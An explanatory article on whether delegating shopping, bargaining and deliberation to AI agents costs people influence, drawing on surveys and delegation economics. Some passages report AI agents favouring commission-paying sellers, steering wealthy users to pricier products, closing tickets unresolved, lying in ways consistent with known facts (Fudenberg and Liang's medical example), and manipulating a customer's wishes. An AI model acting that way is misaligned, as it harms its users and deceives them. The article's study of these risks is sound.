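# Whether people lose influence when AI agents choose, bargain and deliberate for them

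## What it means to delegate a choice, and to lose influence by it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as making offers, buying goods, sending messages or stating positions, whereas an ordinary chatbot produces text and leaves its user to act on it. The person or organization an agent acts for is called the principal, a term from law and economics that also describes the clients of brokers and estate agents. Delegation means letting an agent choose within some limits instead of choosing oneself. People have begun to delegate shopping and haggling to AI agents, and researchers are testing agents that deliberate and vote. Whether people gain or lose influence over what happens when they delegate is disputed, partly because "influence" covers several things, some of which can increase while others decrease.

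Suppose a customer's broadband contract runs out next month, and the provider will renew it at $70 a month unless the customer objects. A better offer probably exists, but finding it would take an evening of comparing tariffs and a long phone call. So the customer instructs an AI agent to find a line at least as fast, pay no more than $60 a month and sign for no longer than a year. Those conditions set the agent's discretion, the range of actions it may take without asking. Within that range, the agent chooses the provider, the price and the other contract terms. If the company that runs the agent earns a commission from one provider, the agent may favour that provider's contract where the customer would have preferred another. In economic models of delegation, bias is the difference between the action the agent prefers and the one the principal, here the customer, prefers.

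In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority describes the change as a move from using tools to "delegating outcomes". A search engine or comparison site can help the broadband customer decide, but the customer still has to make the decision and carry out the switch.

### What people can hand over in late 2026

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the United States in September 2026. Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse can read its user's email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate, and pay with the user's card, and that it keeps working after the user closes the app. A separate system, Sentinel, sits between Muse and the internet. It distinguishes permission to read from permission to change things, puts a time limit on each, lets low-risk tasks through, and holds anything consequential until the user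 approves it. Every action leaves an audit trail. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half.

OpenAI's rival product, Dots, was at first open only to people paying $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI extended it to the $20 subscription and, for the first time, to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases unprompted, but only through accounts the user has connected.

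Surveys give some reason to think there are far fewer delegated purchases than the ten million accounts might suggest. Visa and the polling firm Morning Consult asked 2,000 US adults in January and February 2026 what they would let AI do. Of these, 58% were comfortable with AI comparing prices and 38% with AI completing a purchase, while 60% would not let it spend any amount without their approval. The Norwegian digital-identity company Signicat found a wider gap in Europe when it surveyed 4,050 adults in nine countries, all of whom had applied for a financial product in the past year. *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 65% of them welcomed help with tasks such as finding information and completing forms, but 69% were uncomfortable with AI making purchases for them. Only 19% would trust AI with a low-value purchase and 8% with a high-value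 one, according to *歐洲最新調查：近七成消費者拒絕AI代客結帳* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. *Consumers Want AI to Shop With Them, Not for Them* (2026), which draws on PYMNTS's own survey from May, also reports that consumers are more comfortable with AI helping them shop than with AI handling payments or irreversible decisions.

Setting limits in advance does not seem to reassure people much. In Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, three-quarters of online adults in the US, the UK and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent that pays autonomously, even if they could fix spending limits and rules beforehand. A veto appeals to more people. The payments company Ecommpay surveyed 1,750 consumers in five European countries for *Agentic commerce and consumer trust*, and the most persuasive safeguard was an agent that asks for approval before buying, which 37.1% chose, against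 25.5% for spending limits. Even so, only 13.9% of the same sample wanted an agent to complete purchases with their approval, according to *Half of consumers mistrust AI agents with card details* (Salivio, 2026). Even among people who told YouGov in October 2025 that they were likely to adopt such agents, 81% would not be comfortable with one spending more than $100 without authorisation, and 48% would not allow more than $25.

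These figures call for some caution. Signicat sells identity checks and Visa runs a payment network, so both benefit from the conclusion that agents need trusted infrastructure. The answers also depend a good deal on how the question is worded. The marketing agency Croud reported that 69% of Americans were open to AI purchasing on their behalf, according to MediaPost's *Study* (2026), but people can be open to something without being comfortable with it. Attitudes can also lag behind use. The fraud-prevention company SEON surveyed 2,026 US adults and found that 68% used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week, while 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their card for a purchase they had requested. The discomfort ranged from 34% among Millennials to 65% among Boomers, according to Bacudo's *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (2026). Most respondents, then,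 will delegate the search but want to make the final decision on the payment. Whether making that decision preserves their influence depends on what influence means.

### Outcome influence, relative influence and retained control

*Outcome influence* is how closely results match what the principal wants, compared with the results of acting alone. The broadband customer who would have let their contract renew at $70 gains outcome influence when their agent signs a suitable one at $58. These gains may be largest for people who now get the worst results. The Competition and Markets Authority notes in *Agentic AI and consumers* that comparing tariffs, switching providers and pursuing complaints are most burdensome for households with little time or confidence.

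*Relative influence* is the principal's influence compared with that of other parties, including firms and states, so it also depends on what those parties do. In Visa's companion poll of 512 US business decision-makers, 53% would let AI agents negotiate prices or terms with other AI agents, and 71% were willing to tailor products and offers to customers' shopping agents. If the broadband provider's agent improves faster than the customer's, the provider may keep a growing share of the gain from each contract, even while the customer pays less than before.

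*Retained control* is the principal's ability to see, correct, stop and replace what the agent does. A good contract does not prove that the principal has this control. A customer may be happy with every deal an agent makes but unable to tell how the agent chose, or to switch to a rival product without losing the preferences and history the agent has stored. The authority lists both dangers, and adds that people who delegate for long periods may get worse at noticing errors. Muse's audit trail and approval requests directly protect retained control, but they do not improve the price.

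A gain in one of the three can come with a loss in another. Someone who insists on approving every step retains control but loses influence over the outcome when offers expire in the meantime. Giving an excellent agent full discretion does the reverse, increasing influence over the outcome at the expense of control. A tenant and a landlord whose agents drag out a dispute can both end up poorer, even if the tenant then has the stronger position. "Disempowerment" can mean a loss of any of the three, so a claim that AI agents disempower people is hard to test until it is clear which one is meant.

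Nearly 40% of Americans in Visa's survey said that using an AI agent or tool had led them to buy something they would not normally have considered. For some, the software may have found a product that suited them better than any they knew of, which is a gain in outcome influence. For others, it may have steered them to whatever earned the seller the most. The percentage alone doesn't show how many people were in each group.

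### A bargain over smoke

Economists use a standard example to work out who gains from a bargain. A factory's smoke does $100 of damage to a neighbour, and the factory could stop the smoke for $60. Stopping it therefore creates a surplus, or total gain from the deal, of $40. The law gives one side an entitlement, which is the legal right from which bargaining starts. Either the neighbour has a right to clean air or the factory has a right to pollute.

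If the neighbour holds the right, the factory cleans up and pays the $60. It would rather buy permission to keep smoking, but it would pay at most $60, and the neighbour would accept no less than $100. If the factory holds the right, the neighbour can pay it to clean up. The factory will accept anything above $60 and the neighbour will pay anything below $100, so they can agree on any price in between.

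| Who holds the right | What happens | Neighbour | Factory | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | Factory cleans | $0 | −$60 | −$60 |
| Factory | No deal, smoke continues | −$100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Factory | Deal at $65 | −$65 | +$5 | −$60 |
| Factory | Deal at $95 | −$95 | +$35 | −$60 |

If the two can strike a deal, the smoke stops no matter who holds the right. Economists call the general result the Coase theorem, after Ronald Coase, who argued for it in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If entitlements are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the arrangement with the greatest total value, no matter who holds the entitlement at the start. The entitlement still determines who pays, and if the factory holds it, the split of the $40 depends on bargaining skill.

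Coase stressed that bargaining always costs something. Transaction costs are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing the deal. If lawyers and lost evenings would cost $45, which is more than the surplus, no deal happens and the smoke continues, although stopping it would cost less than the harm it does. If AI agents could settle the matter for $5, a deal would be worthwhile and leave $35 to divide. The effect could be larger where the harm is spread thinly. A hundred households that each lose $1 to the smoke will not each give up an evening to save that dollar, but their agents might negotiate for them. The policy researcher Séb Krier bases a proposal for bargaining through personal agents on this possibility. Even if negotiation were cheap, each household would still be tempted to let the other ninety-nine pay.

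Suppose the factory holds the right and the neighbour's agent settles at $95. The neighbour is $5 better off than with no deal, and the factory is $35 better off. Whether the neighbour has gained outcome influence depends on what would have happened without the agent. If the neighbour would never have negotiated, the agent has brought a gain of $5. If the neighbour would have negotiated a price of $80 in person, delegating has cost $15. The neighbour's relative influence is low in either case, because the neighbour has captured only an eighth of the surplus. Retained control depends instead on whether the neighbour could read the offers as they went out and call the agent off before it signed.

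The neighbour may well be satisfied with paying $95, because the air is clean and the bill is lower than the damage. Someone who does not know that cleaning costs $60 cannot tell that a much better price was available. Satisfaction is therefore weak evidence about influence, and experiments such as Anthropic's Project Deal, in which AI agents traded for people, are more useful when they record prices as well as satisfaction.

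There is also a limit to what bargaining skill can achieve. Even the best possible agent, working for a neighbour without the right to clean air, could only bring the price down to just over $60. A neighbour who holds the right pays nothing and needs no agent. In this example, the right is worth at least $60 to the neighbour, while the two sides have only $40 to bargain over. Someone's relative influence may therefore depend less on their agent than on who wrote the rules about smoke, and people do not usually settle those rules by bargaining alone.

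### Bargaining, voting and deliberation

In a hypothetical town of five residents, a factory can legally emit smoke. Three residents gain $10 each from the factory running as it does, and the other two lose $100 each. The town can decide what to do about the smoke in different ways.

In a bargain, nothing changes unless everyone whose rights are at stake agrees. The two who suffer from the smoke could put in $30 each and pay the other three $20 each, and all five would be better off than with the smoke. How strongly people feel affects a bargain only through what they can pay, so the smoke stays if the two have no money to spare.

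In a vote, the town counts ballots under a rule set beforehand, and the result binds the losers. Here the town votes three to two to allow the smoke, though it does $200 of harm for $30 of benefit. Each resident's vote counts equally, regardless of how rich they are or how strongly they feel.

Deliberation means reaching a collective decision by exchanging reasons. One of the two might describe what the smoke does to a child with asthma, and one of the three might then stop wanting the $10, even though no money has changed hands. Unlike bargaining and voting, which take the residents' wishes as given, deliberation may change them. In practice the three methods mix. In parliaments, for example, members debate and parties trade concessions before the vote.

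An agent needs different things to bargain and to vote. To bargain well, it has to know the most its principal would pay and keep that figure from the other side. A factory that learns its neighbour would pay up to $100, for example, has little reason to accept $70. In a simple yes-or-no vote, a more skilled agent's ballot carries no extra weight, but the agent still has to know which option its principal prefers. If it misjudges that preference, the principal's side loses a vote and the other side gains one.

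Deliberation requires more of an agent, which would have to know what its principal would think after hearing new arguments. Much depends on whether the person is present. An AI mediator helps people who are present deliberate, for instance by drafting a statement that all five residents might accept. An AI representative speaks, bargains or votes for one person who is absent. The resident who gains $10 still hears about the child with asthma when a mediator is used, but a representative may hear the argument and concede the point, and the resident may learn only that the smoke will stop.

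## What economic theory says about handing decisions to an agent

An agent is useful because it knows things its principal does not or has time its principal lacks, but this also makes it hard for the principal to notice when the agent has chosen badly. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, when Bengt Holmström developed a simple model of it. The model, which covers only outcome influence, compares a principal who decides alone with one who delegates the whole decision and one who delegates it within limits.

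### The standard model of delegation

Suppose the broadband customer has only the speed of the line left to decide. The household needs a speed between 0 and 1,000 megabits per second, and as far as the customer knows, every speed in that range is equally likely to be the right one. The agent knows the right speed from the household's usage records. But it earns more on faster lines, so it always prefers one somewhat faster than the household needs. Providers also sell lines above 1,000 megabits per second.

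Dividing by 1,000 puts everything on a scale from 0 to 1. Let t be the speed that suits the household (economists call it the state), a the speed the agent picks and b the agent's bias. The agent's favourite choice is t + b. The customer's loss is (a − t)², so doubling the miss makes the loss four times as large. The customer cannot pay the agent to choose better, and can only decide which speeds to allow. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) studies decisions of this kind, in which no money changes hands, and *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) uses exactly the version above.

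If the customer decides alone, the best choice is the middle, a = 1/2, and the loss averages 1/12, or about 0.083. If the agent has full discretion, it picks t + b and the loss is always b².

Now suppose the customer forbids anything above a cap c. When t is below c − b, the cap does not bind and the agent picks its favourite. Otherwise it picks c. The expected loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3,

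where the first term covers the states in which the agent gets its favourite and the second covers those in which it runs into the cap. Raising c a little changes the loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which equals zero at c = 1 − b. Putting that value back into the formula gives a loss of b² − (4/3)b³. The result holds for b up to one half. At b = 1/2 the best cap is 1/2 too, and since the agent never wants less than that, it always picks the cap and has no discretion left.

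| Bias b | Full discretion | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Customer fixes a = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

At b = 0.1 the cap hardly matters, because the agent knows a lot and distorts the choice very little. At b = 0.3 full discretion is worse than no delegation, but delegation with a cap is better than both. The typical miss (the square root of the average loss) is 300 megabits with full discretion, 289 if the customer orders a 500-megabit line without delegating, and 232 if the agent may choose anything up to 700. At this level of b, the customer should therefore delegate if they can set a cap, but keep the decision if the only alternative is full discretion.

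The best cap is the speed the customer would choose on learning only that the agent had hit the limit. With b = 0.3, the cap is 700 megabits. It binds whenever the household needs more than 400, and the average need between 400 and 1,000 is 700. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, set out the same condition for a wider class of preferences and probabilities, and show that a more biased agent should get less discretion. In this example, the cap never leaves the customer worse off than full discretion would. Even if the household needs 1,000 megabits, the capped agent falls 300 short, while an uncapped agent would overshoot by the same amount.

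All of this assumes the limit holds. If the customer raises the cap whenever the agent asks, the agent has full discretion again. It matters less whether the limit comes from the customer, the company that runs the agent or the law.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an AI agent can depart from its principal's wishes even though it has no interests of its own. Instructions are never complete, and an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The agent also reads things its principal never sees, such as a seller's page, and may act on information the principal would have rejected. Some departures may depend on the user's wealth. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses the term "adversarial delegation" for an agent that recommends more expensive products to users it takes to be rich. The economic model represents all these departures as a bias,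 b, which has only a size and a direction. A commission, a vague instruction and a misleading web page could therefore all produce the same b, although a customer would fix each of them differently.

### Other kinds of limit

In the example above, a cap is the best possible limit, and Goltsman and colleagues prove that adding chance cannot improve on it. But this result depends on what the customer believes about t. Consider an example adapted from Jia's *Random Cap* (2026), in which the household needs either 400 or 900 megabits, with equal probability, and the agent always wants 100 more than the household needs. The customer can allow exactly two speeds, 400 and 900. When the household needs 400, the agent wants 500 and picks 400 because it is closer than 900. When the household needs 900, the agent picks 900, so the customer loses nothing in either case. No cap can achieve this, because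 a cap high enough to allow 900 also lets the agent buy 500 when the household needs only 400.

A principal new to a decision may not know how likely each state is. One cautious approach is to choose the rule with the least bad worst case. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, apply this test to the standard model and find that no fixed limit helps. A cap of 700 still leaves the customer with a miss of 300 in every state below 400, any of which might be the true one. So the best fixed rule is full discretion if b is at most one half, and no discretion if b is larger.

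A rule that involves chance does better. For b = 1/2, He and colleagues consider a principal who fixes the action at 1/4 with probability one third and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1. The worst expected loss falls from 1/4 to 3/16, because the two arrangements do worst in different states. Their optimal rule has a default action that is always available, a forbidden gap just above it, and sometimes a higher range within which the agent may choose freely. At b = 1/2, the default is about 0.41, the gap runs from there to 0.59, and the worst loss falls further, to about 0.17. The gap prevents the agent from going slightly above the default without good reason, but still allows a much higher action when the need is plainly high. Jia studies a principal who knows only the average state, not the odds of each state, and finds that a randomly drawn cap beats every fixed one.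 Few people will want to set their agent's budget by lottery, and Jia concedes that lotteries over legal caps are uncommon. A default with a forbidden gap above it seems more practical.

When a strongly biased agent makes two decisions, capping each one separately can leave it no discretion. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that a joint budget does better in that case. A customer who worries that an agent will overspend on both broadband and mobile service might therefore set a single budget for the two.

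In the original broadband example, the instruction to find a line at least as fast for no more than $60 is a rule about which proposals to accept. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) surveys research on such rules. In one model, by Jon Kleinberg and Robert Kleinberg, a well-chosen threshold gives the principal, on average, at least half the value they would get by seeing every option and picking the best. This guarantee holds only if the principal can check what a proposal is worth. If checking costs money and the agent knows that a check is unlikely, it may misdescribe the offer. Having several agents compete for the same job can also help, though how much depends on what each agent knows.

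Consumers tend to prefer a veto to limits set in advance, but theory is less favourable to vetoes. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) reports two earlier results. Wouter Dessein found that when the principal cannot choose what happens after a refusal, full delegation is better than keeping a veto unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Tymofiy Mylovanov found that when the principal can choose the fallback, a veto can match the best limits. So how much outcome influence an approval button gives a customer depends on whether pressing "no" renews the old $70 contract or produces something the customer picked in advance. A veto also provides retained control, which neither result measures.

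### Formal and real authority

Another weakness of an approval button is that people may press it without knowing what they are approving. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. A manager who signs whatever a well-informed subordinate proposes still has formal authority but has lost real authority.

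Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgency and lenient rules among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority. All of these can arise with a personal agent. A customer who receives forty approval requests a day will read few of them closely, and a deal that expires in ten minutes leaves no time to compare tariffs. A system such as Muse, which requests approval only for consequential actions, reduces the overload but leaves the software to decide what counts as consequential.

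Giving an agent real authority also has the benefit of encouraging initiative. Ball and Gao model an agent that must spend effort to learn the state. If the principal allows too little discretion, learning isn't worth the effort. The best set of permitted choices often leaves out the one the agent would make in ignorance, so that an uninformed agent faces only unattractive options. In some cases the principal does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one, because punishing ignorance this way then harms the principal less. An AI agent does not get tired, but its searches use computing time that somebody has to pay for, so a provider that charges a flat monthly fee has a reason to let its agent stop searching early.

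When a firm rents an AI system, it delegates judgement to a system whose boundaries the vendor has already fixed. Park (2026) calls this "stacked delegation" in *Behavioural feasible set*. Vendors train their models to follow chosen values such as safety and honesty, which is known as alignment. The firm can change its prompts and workflows, but it cannot undo that training. Park models the result as a set of reachable recommendations centred on the system's default behaviour. Prompts can change which recommendation the system gives within that set, but they cannot enlarge the set.

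The more strongly a system favours one option by default, the larger the shift needed to reverse its choice. Park measures this shift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A system that favours one of two options in 90% of runs needs a shift of 0.51 to reach an even split, while one that favours it in 99% of runs needs a shift of 1.61, about three times as large. To test whether such limits constrain models in practice, Park put 20 two-option business decisions to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, and compared versions of Llama from before and after alignment. The aligned version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it a legitimate reason to, and the commercial models were about as rigid or more so. In a separate ranking task, alignment changed which stakeholders the model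 put first.

The comparison of the two Llama versions is good evidence that alignment causes the rigidity, but weaker evidence that the rigidity harms users. A system that will not trade away physical safety under pressure may be doing what the firm's own directors would want on reflection. A firm can also change vendors or train an open model itself, which Park does not consider. Still, the agent can choose only options that both the customer's cap and the vendor's training permit, so if the vendor has excluded the option the customer wants, no instruction from the customer will restore it.

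### Agents as commitments in bargaining

In bargaining, a difference between agent and principal can be an advantage, although so far it has mostly been a drawback. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, trace the idea to Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that a negotiator can gain by sending a delegate with different incentives. The best delegate is usually less eager than the negotiator to reach agreement.

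The bargain over smoke shows how this works. When the factory holds the right to pollute, any price between $60 and $100 would suit both sides. Suppose the neighbour sends an agent that will pay at most $65. The factory can accept $65 and gain $5, or refuse and gain nothing. If it believes the agent won't pay more, it accepts, and the neighbour keeps $35 of the $40 surplus. Bargaining in person, the neighbour might have given way and paid $80.

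For this to work, the factory has to see the limit and believe that nobody will change it. If the neighbour can phone the agent and raise the offer, the factory will wait for the call. The neighbour gains outcome influence and relative influence by giving up retained control, at least until the bargain is over. A stop button may make an agent safer but weaken its bargaining position if the other side knows about it.

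The factory can do the same with an agent that accepts no less than $95, which would leave the neighbour only $5. If both sides commit, the neighbour's agent will pay no more than $65, so there is no deal and the $40 gain is lost. Hadfield and Koh call the choice of such agents a "preference selection game" and warn that it could become a race to the bottom. People have always been able to hire stubborn lawyers, but they had to choose from the lawyers who exist. The designer of an AI agent can choose its preferences much more freely, which makes the advantage easier to obtain and deadlock more likely.

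### Delegating to an AI whose aims are uncertain

The standard model assumes that the customer knows b, but someone using a new AI system usually does not. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that whether it is still rational to delegate depends on the agent's accuracy, how well its values match the principal's, and its "reach", meaning the options available to it.

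Delegating every possible decision to an agent requires a degree of trust that few people could say they have in any adviser. If the agent and the principal share the same values, the principal must trust the agent's estimates completely. Whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must come to expect at least that much too, for any quantity and any amount. If their values may differ, she must also agree with the agent's preferences between actions once she has learned what it believes and wants.

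Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can first rule out one of the two values that are not in the box. If he shared Alice's values, his choices would bring her 2.33 on average. But Bob's own payoff is Alice's plus 4 or minus 3, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens a box that is bad for her and sometimes leaves a good one shut. His choices bring her only 1.92 on average, so she does better deciding for herself. In another example, Bob thinks exactly as Alice does but can reach five boxes, while she can reach only three. Delegating raises her average result from 0.67 to 1.90, so she would gain even after paying Bob a sizeable fee. Similarly, a shopping agent that has read every tariff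 in the country may be worth using because it can consider more options than its user, even if it slightly favours its partners.

These results assume that both sides calculate expected values consistently, which people do not always do and language models may not either. Herrmann and colleagues treat their theorem on universal delegation as a lower bound on the difficulty of justifying it, because handing every decision to an opaque agent can only be harder to justify than handing every decision to a transparent and rational one.

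Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI system whose goal is either to help or to harm, and whose user cannot tell which. In their medical example, a treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the rest by the same amount. Without further information, the best policy is to treat nobody, for a payoff of zero. The doctor gives the AI a new piece of patient data that splits the population into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. The best and worst outcomes both arise when the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. In the best, the AI reports this, the doctor treats that group, and the payoff is 0.4. In the worst, the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. This lie is consistent with everything the doctor already knew, because two thirds of 60% is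 40%. The doctor therefore treats the larger group, none of whom benefit, and the payoff is −0.6.

Checking an AI against known facts therefore does not rule out serious harm. Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many cases the AI can affect. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI sees only a feature that marks out 1% of them, at most that 1% can get the wrong treatment because of it. More generally, they advise revealing features that pick out rare groups with a high need and lumping everyone else together. The protection is weaker where about half the population needs treatment, because a dishonest system can then direct treatment at the other 99% just as plausibly. Real systems are rarely fully aligned with the user or fully opposed, and work by He and colleagues offers some help for the cases in between. Their rule with a default and a gap still gives the best guarantee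 even if the principal knows only an upper bound on the agent's bias.

### AI clones and the number of traits

An unbiased agent can still misrepresent the person it represents by getting them slightly wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) models a dating platform where AI imitations of the users meet one another. Each person is a point in a space with one dimension per trait. The person searching is at the centre, everyone else is placed at random within a distance of 1, and closer matches are better. A clone's position is the person's true position plus a random error on every trait. The platform can compare any number of clones, while someone who searches in person meets only a few people but judges them correctly.

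If people differ on a single trait, the closest match among m people met in person is on average 1/(m + 1) away. Comparing more clones eventually stops helping, because two clones can match perfectly while their errors hide a real difference between the people. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.05, meeting 17 people in person works better than using a platform with unlimited candidates. Liang proves that, for any number of traits, meeting enough people in person beats such a platform, and that when there are enough traits, meeting two people is enough. In a simulation with larger errors (a standard deviation of about 0.22) and 10,000 candidates, the platform did better than two meetings in person up to about 150 traits, and worse beyond that.

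The margin in this theorem is very small. With 150 traits, a person picked at random lies on average 0.993 from the centre, and the better of two lies at 0.990. Almost everybody is equally unsuitable, so meeting two people is only slightly better than taking the first, and the platform is only slightly worse. The clone's errors are also large compared with the differences between people. Because everyone has to fit within a distance of 1, each trait varies less as the number of traits grows, while the clone's error on each trait stays the same. At 150 traits, that error is nearly three times as large as the variation in the trait.

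The sounder conclusion is that searching more widely cannot make up for an agent's poor picture of its principal, but improving that picture leads to better matches. Liang shows that, for any given number of traits, the distance to the best match falls towards zero as the clones become accurate. Liang also notes that the pessimistic result need not hold if only a few traits matter, or if some traits predict the others. An agent that searches widely should therefore do well at choosing broadband, which involves a handful of features, but choosing a childminder or a flatmate is harder.

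Liang's model also shows how some users could lose influence relative to others. Suppose the platform knows more about one group of users than another and so builds better clones of them. Even if people in both groups are equally suitable, the platform is more likely to pick someone from the group it knows better, and that probability approaches one as the number of traits grows. Someone who keeps their data private may therefore lose matches without knowing why.

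### Changing wishes and many principals

All these models take the principal's wishes as given. In the standard model, the loss (a − t)² shrinks by the same amount whether the agent's choice moves towards what the household wants or the household's wishes move towards the agent's choice. An agent with b = 0.3 that persuades its customer to want 300 megabits more cuts the measured loss from 0.09 to zero, while the customer pays for the same oversized line. Herrmann and colleagues mention manipulation among the options a capable agent might have, but their framework also keeps the principal's values fixed. A theory that allowed wishes to change would need a way to distinguish a customer who has learned something from one who has been manipulated, which the loss formula does not provide.

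The models also mostly cover one principal at a time, but Hadfield and Koh consider what happens when many people delegate. An agent's shopping mistakes hurt its own principal, but they need not affect prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and cancel out. If many people use the same few agents, and those agents all favor one marketplace, the mistakes add up and prices stop reflecting what people want. However, Hadfield and Koh also cite a model in which AI agents' distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall, despite the mistakes.

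Search has a similar problem. The first tenant whose agent checks every new listing within a minute gains an advantage over tenants who look in the evening. Once all tenants have such agents, hundreds of applications may reach the same landlord at once. Hadfield and Koh consider it an open question whether that congestion would cancel out the benefits of easier search.

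## The view that personal AI agents give people more influence

Some supporters of AI agents think they could give influence to people who have little of it today because the gains from organising don't justify the effort and expense. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the fullest version of this argument. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.

Housing is a typical case. A few homeowners who dislike a planned building have a lot to lose, so they turn up at the planning meeting. Blocking the building raises rents and lengthens commutes for thousands of other people, but each of them loses only a little, and most never hear about the meeting. A factory with lawyers has a similar advantage over a poor neighbourhood. Governments respond with bans, taxes and permits. Krier sees these largely as substitutes for deals that people would make if transaction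 costs were lower. Agents that could bargain at a cost of pennies would remove the main reason for these substitutes. They could also express preferences too detailed for a ballot, such as that a resident will put up with loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays.

### Charging trucks to use a street

In Krier's first example, a family has a child with asthma, and its agent posts a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A delivery company's agent adds up the households' prices and compares the total with the cost of a detour. Suppose there are 40 households and the detour costs $3. If every household asks for five cents, the company pays $2 and the truck drives through. If the family with the asthmatic child asks for $4 instead, the total is $5.95 and the truck takes the detour. When a neighbour in labour has to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price to zero or even pay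 other drivers to clear the way. Automated escrow handles the payments, and the courts can step in if a company refuses to pay.

A ban on diesel trucks would also protect the child, but it would apply even in the weeks when the family is away. Under Krier's scheme, the family gains outcome influence without lobbying anyone. This assumes that residents have a right to charge for pollution of their air, a question Krier leaves to courts and legislatures. It also assumes that people on the next street have agents, since otherwise the truck will pollute their air without paying.

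Competition between streets keeps prices reasonable. If a household demanded $50 out of greed, the truck would go elsewhere and the household would earn nothing. Bargaining is harder when the buyer cannot go elsewhere and needs everyone's consent.

### Residents and a developer

In Krier's example, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood must pay every homeowner enough to agree. One resident could hold up the project by demanding an absurd sum. To prevent this, the homeowners pool their agents. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, the developer pays all the homeowners at a common price. Krier argues that exaggerating is pointless, because it can prevent the deal but cannot raise a resident's own payment.

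Whether that is true depends on how the price is set. Suppose nine of ten homeowners would accept $20,000 each, and the tenth, whose windows would face the building, wants $100,000. The total harm to them is $280,000, and the developer would pay up to $500,000, so a deal would create a surplus of $220,000. If the software sets a common price based on the residents' own figures, that price has to be $100,000 each, or $1 million in total, and the developer walks away. The tenth homeowner also has a reason to exaggerate whenever the developer might be able to afford more, because that homeowner's figure sets the price for everyone.

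*Second-Best Mechanisms for Land Assembly and Hold-Out Problems* (Grossman, Pincus and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme for land sales in which the buyers' bids set the price. Several developers bid, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Each owner receives a share fixed in advance, and the sale goes through only if every share covers its owner's minimum. Owners can't change the price by exaggerating their minimums, so they have no reason to lie. Grossman and colleagues prove that no other rule creates larger total gains while also rewarding honesty, leaving nobody worse off and needing no outside money. They also prove that no rule of this kind completes every worthwhile deal, and they concede that theirs may do little about holdouts.

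If an auction brought in $500,000 in the example above, equal shares would give each homeowner $50,000, and the tenth would honestly refuse. A bigger share for the tenth would save the deal, but somebody would have to set it beforehand using public information, such as which way the windows face. If the shares depended on what the homeowners claimed, they would again gain by exaggerating.

A deal becomes less likely as the number of homeowners grows. If each has a 95% chance of finding the offer acceptable, independently of the others, then ten homeowners all agree about 60% of the time and a hundred all agree about 0.6% of the time. *Concordance among Holdouts* (Kominers and Weyl, 2010) describes the general result. As more owners can each refuse, the buyer has to offer every one of them close to the most that any owner might want, and voluntary trade eventually disappears. This happens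 even if everybody is honest. Faster negotiation does not help, because the problem comes from the owners' right to refuse and from only the owners knowing their own minimums.

### Making refusal expensive

Krier expects that some residents will still name absurd prices, and adds two safeguards. The first discourages such claims by taxing whatever price a resident declares, so someone who claims $10 million to block a building also pays tax on $10 million. The economist Arnold Harberger first proposed such a tax. *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2016) develops a version in which owners must also sell to anyone who offers the declared price, which discourages them from declaring too little. Krier does not mention this duty to sell.

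Posner and Weyl's later book, *Radical Markets*, calculates that the two pressures balance, so that owners declare their true value, only when the tax rate equals the yearly chance that someone who values the property more will turn up. It recommends about 7% for typical assets. At that rate, adding $100,000 to the declared price costs $7,000 a year, which is worth paying only if the chance of selling at the higher price is above 7%. An owner with no buyer in sight therefore has no reason to exaggerate, but a homeowner who knows that a developer needs the last house on the street may put the chance at 50% and would pay the $7,000. The tax therefore works better against habitual exaggeration, Krier's main target, than against a single well-timed demand. It also charges people for being attached to their homes. Someone who would not leave for less than $1 million would owe $70,000 a year, even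 if the house would sell for half that on the market.

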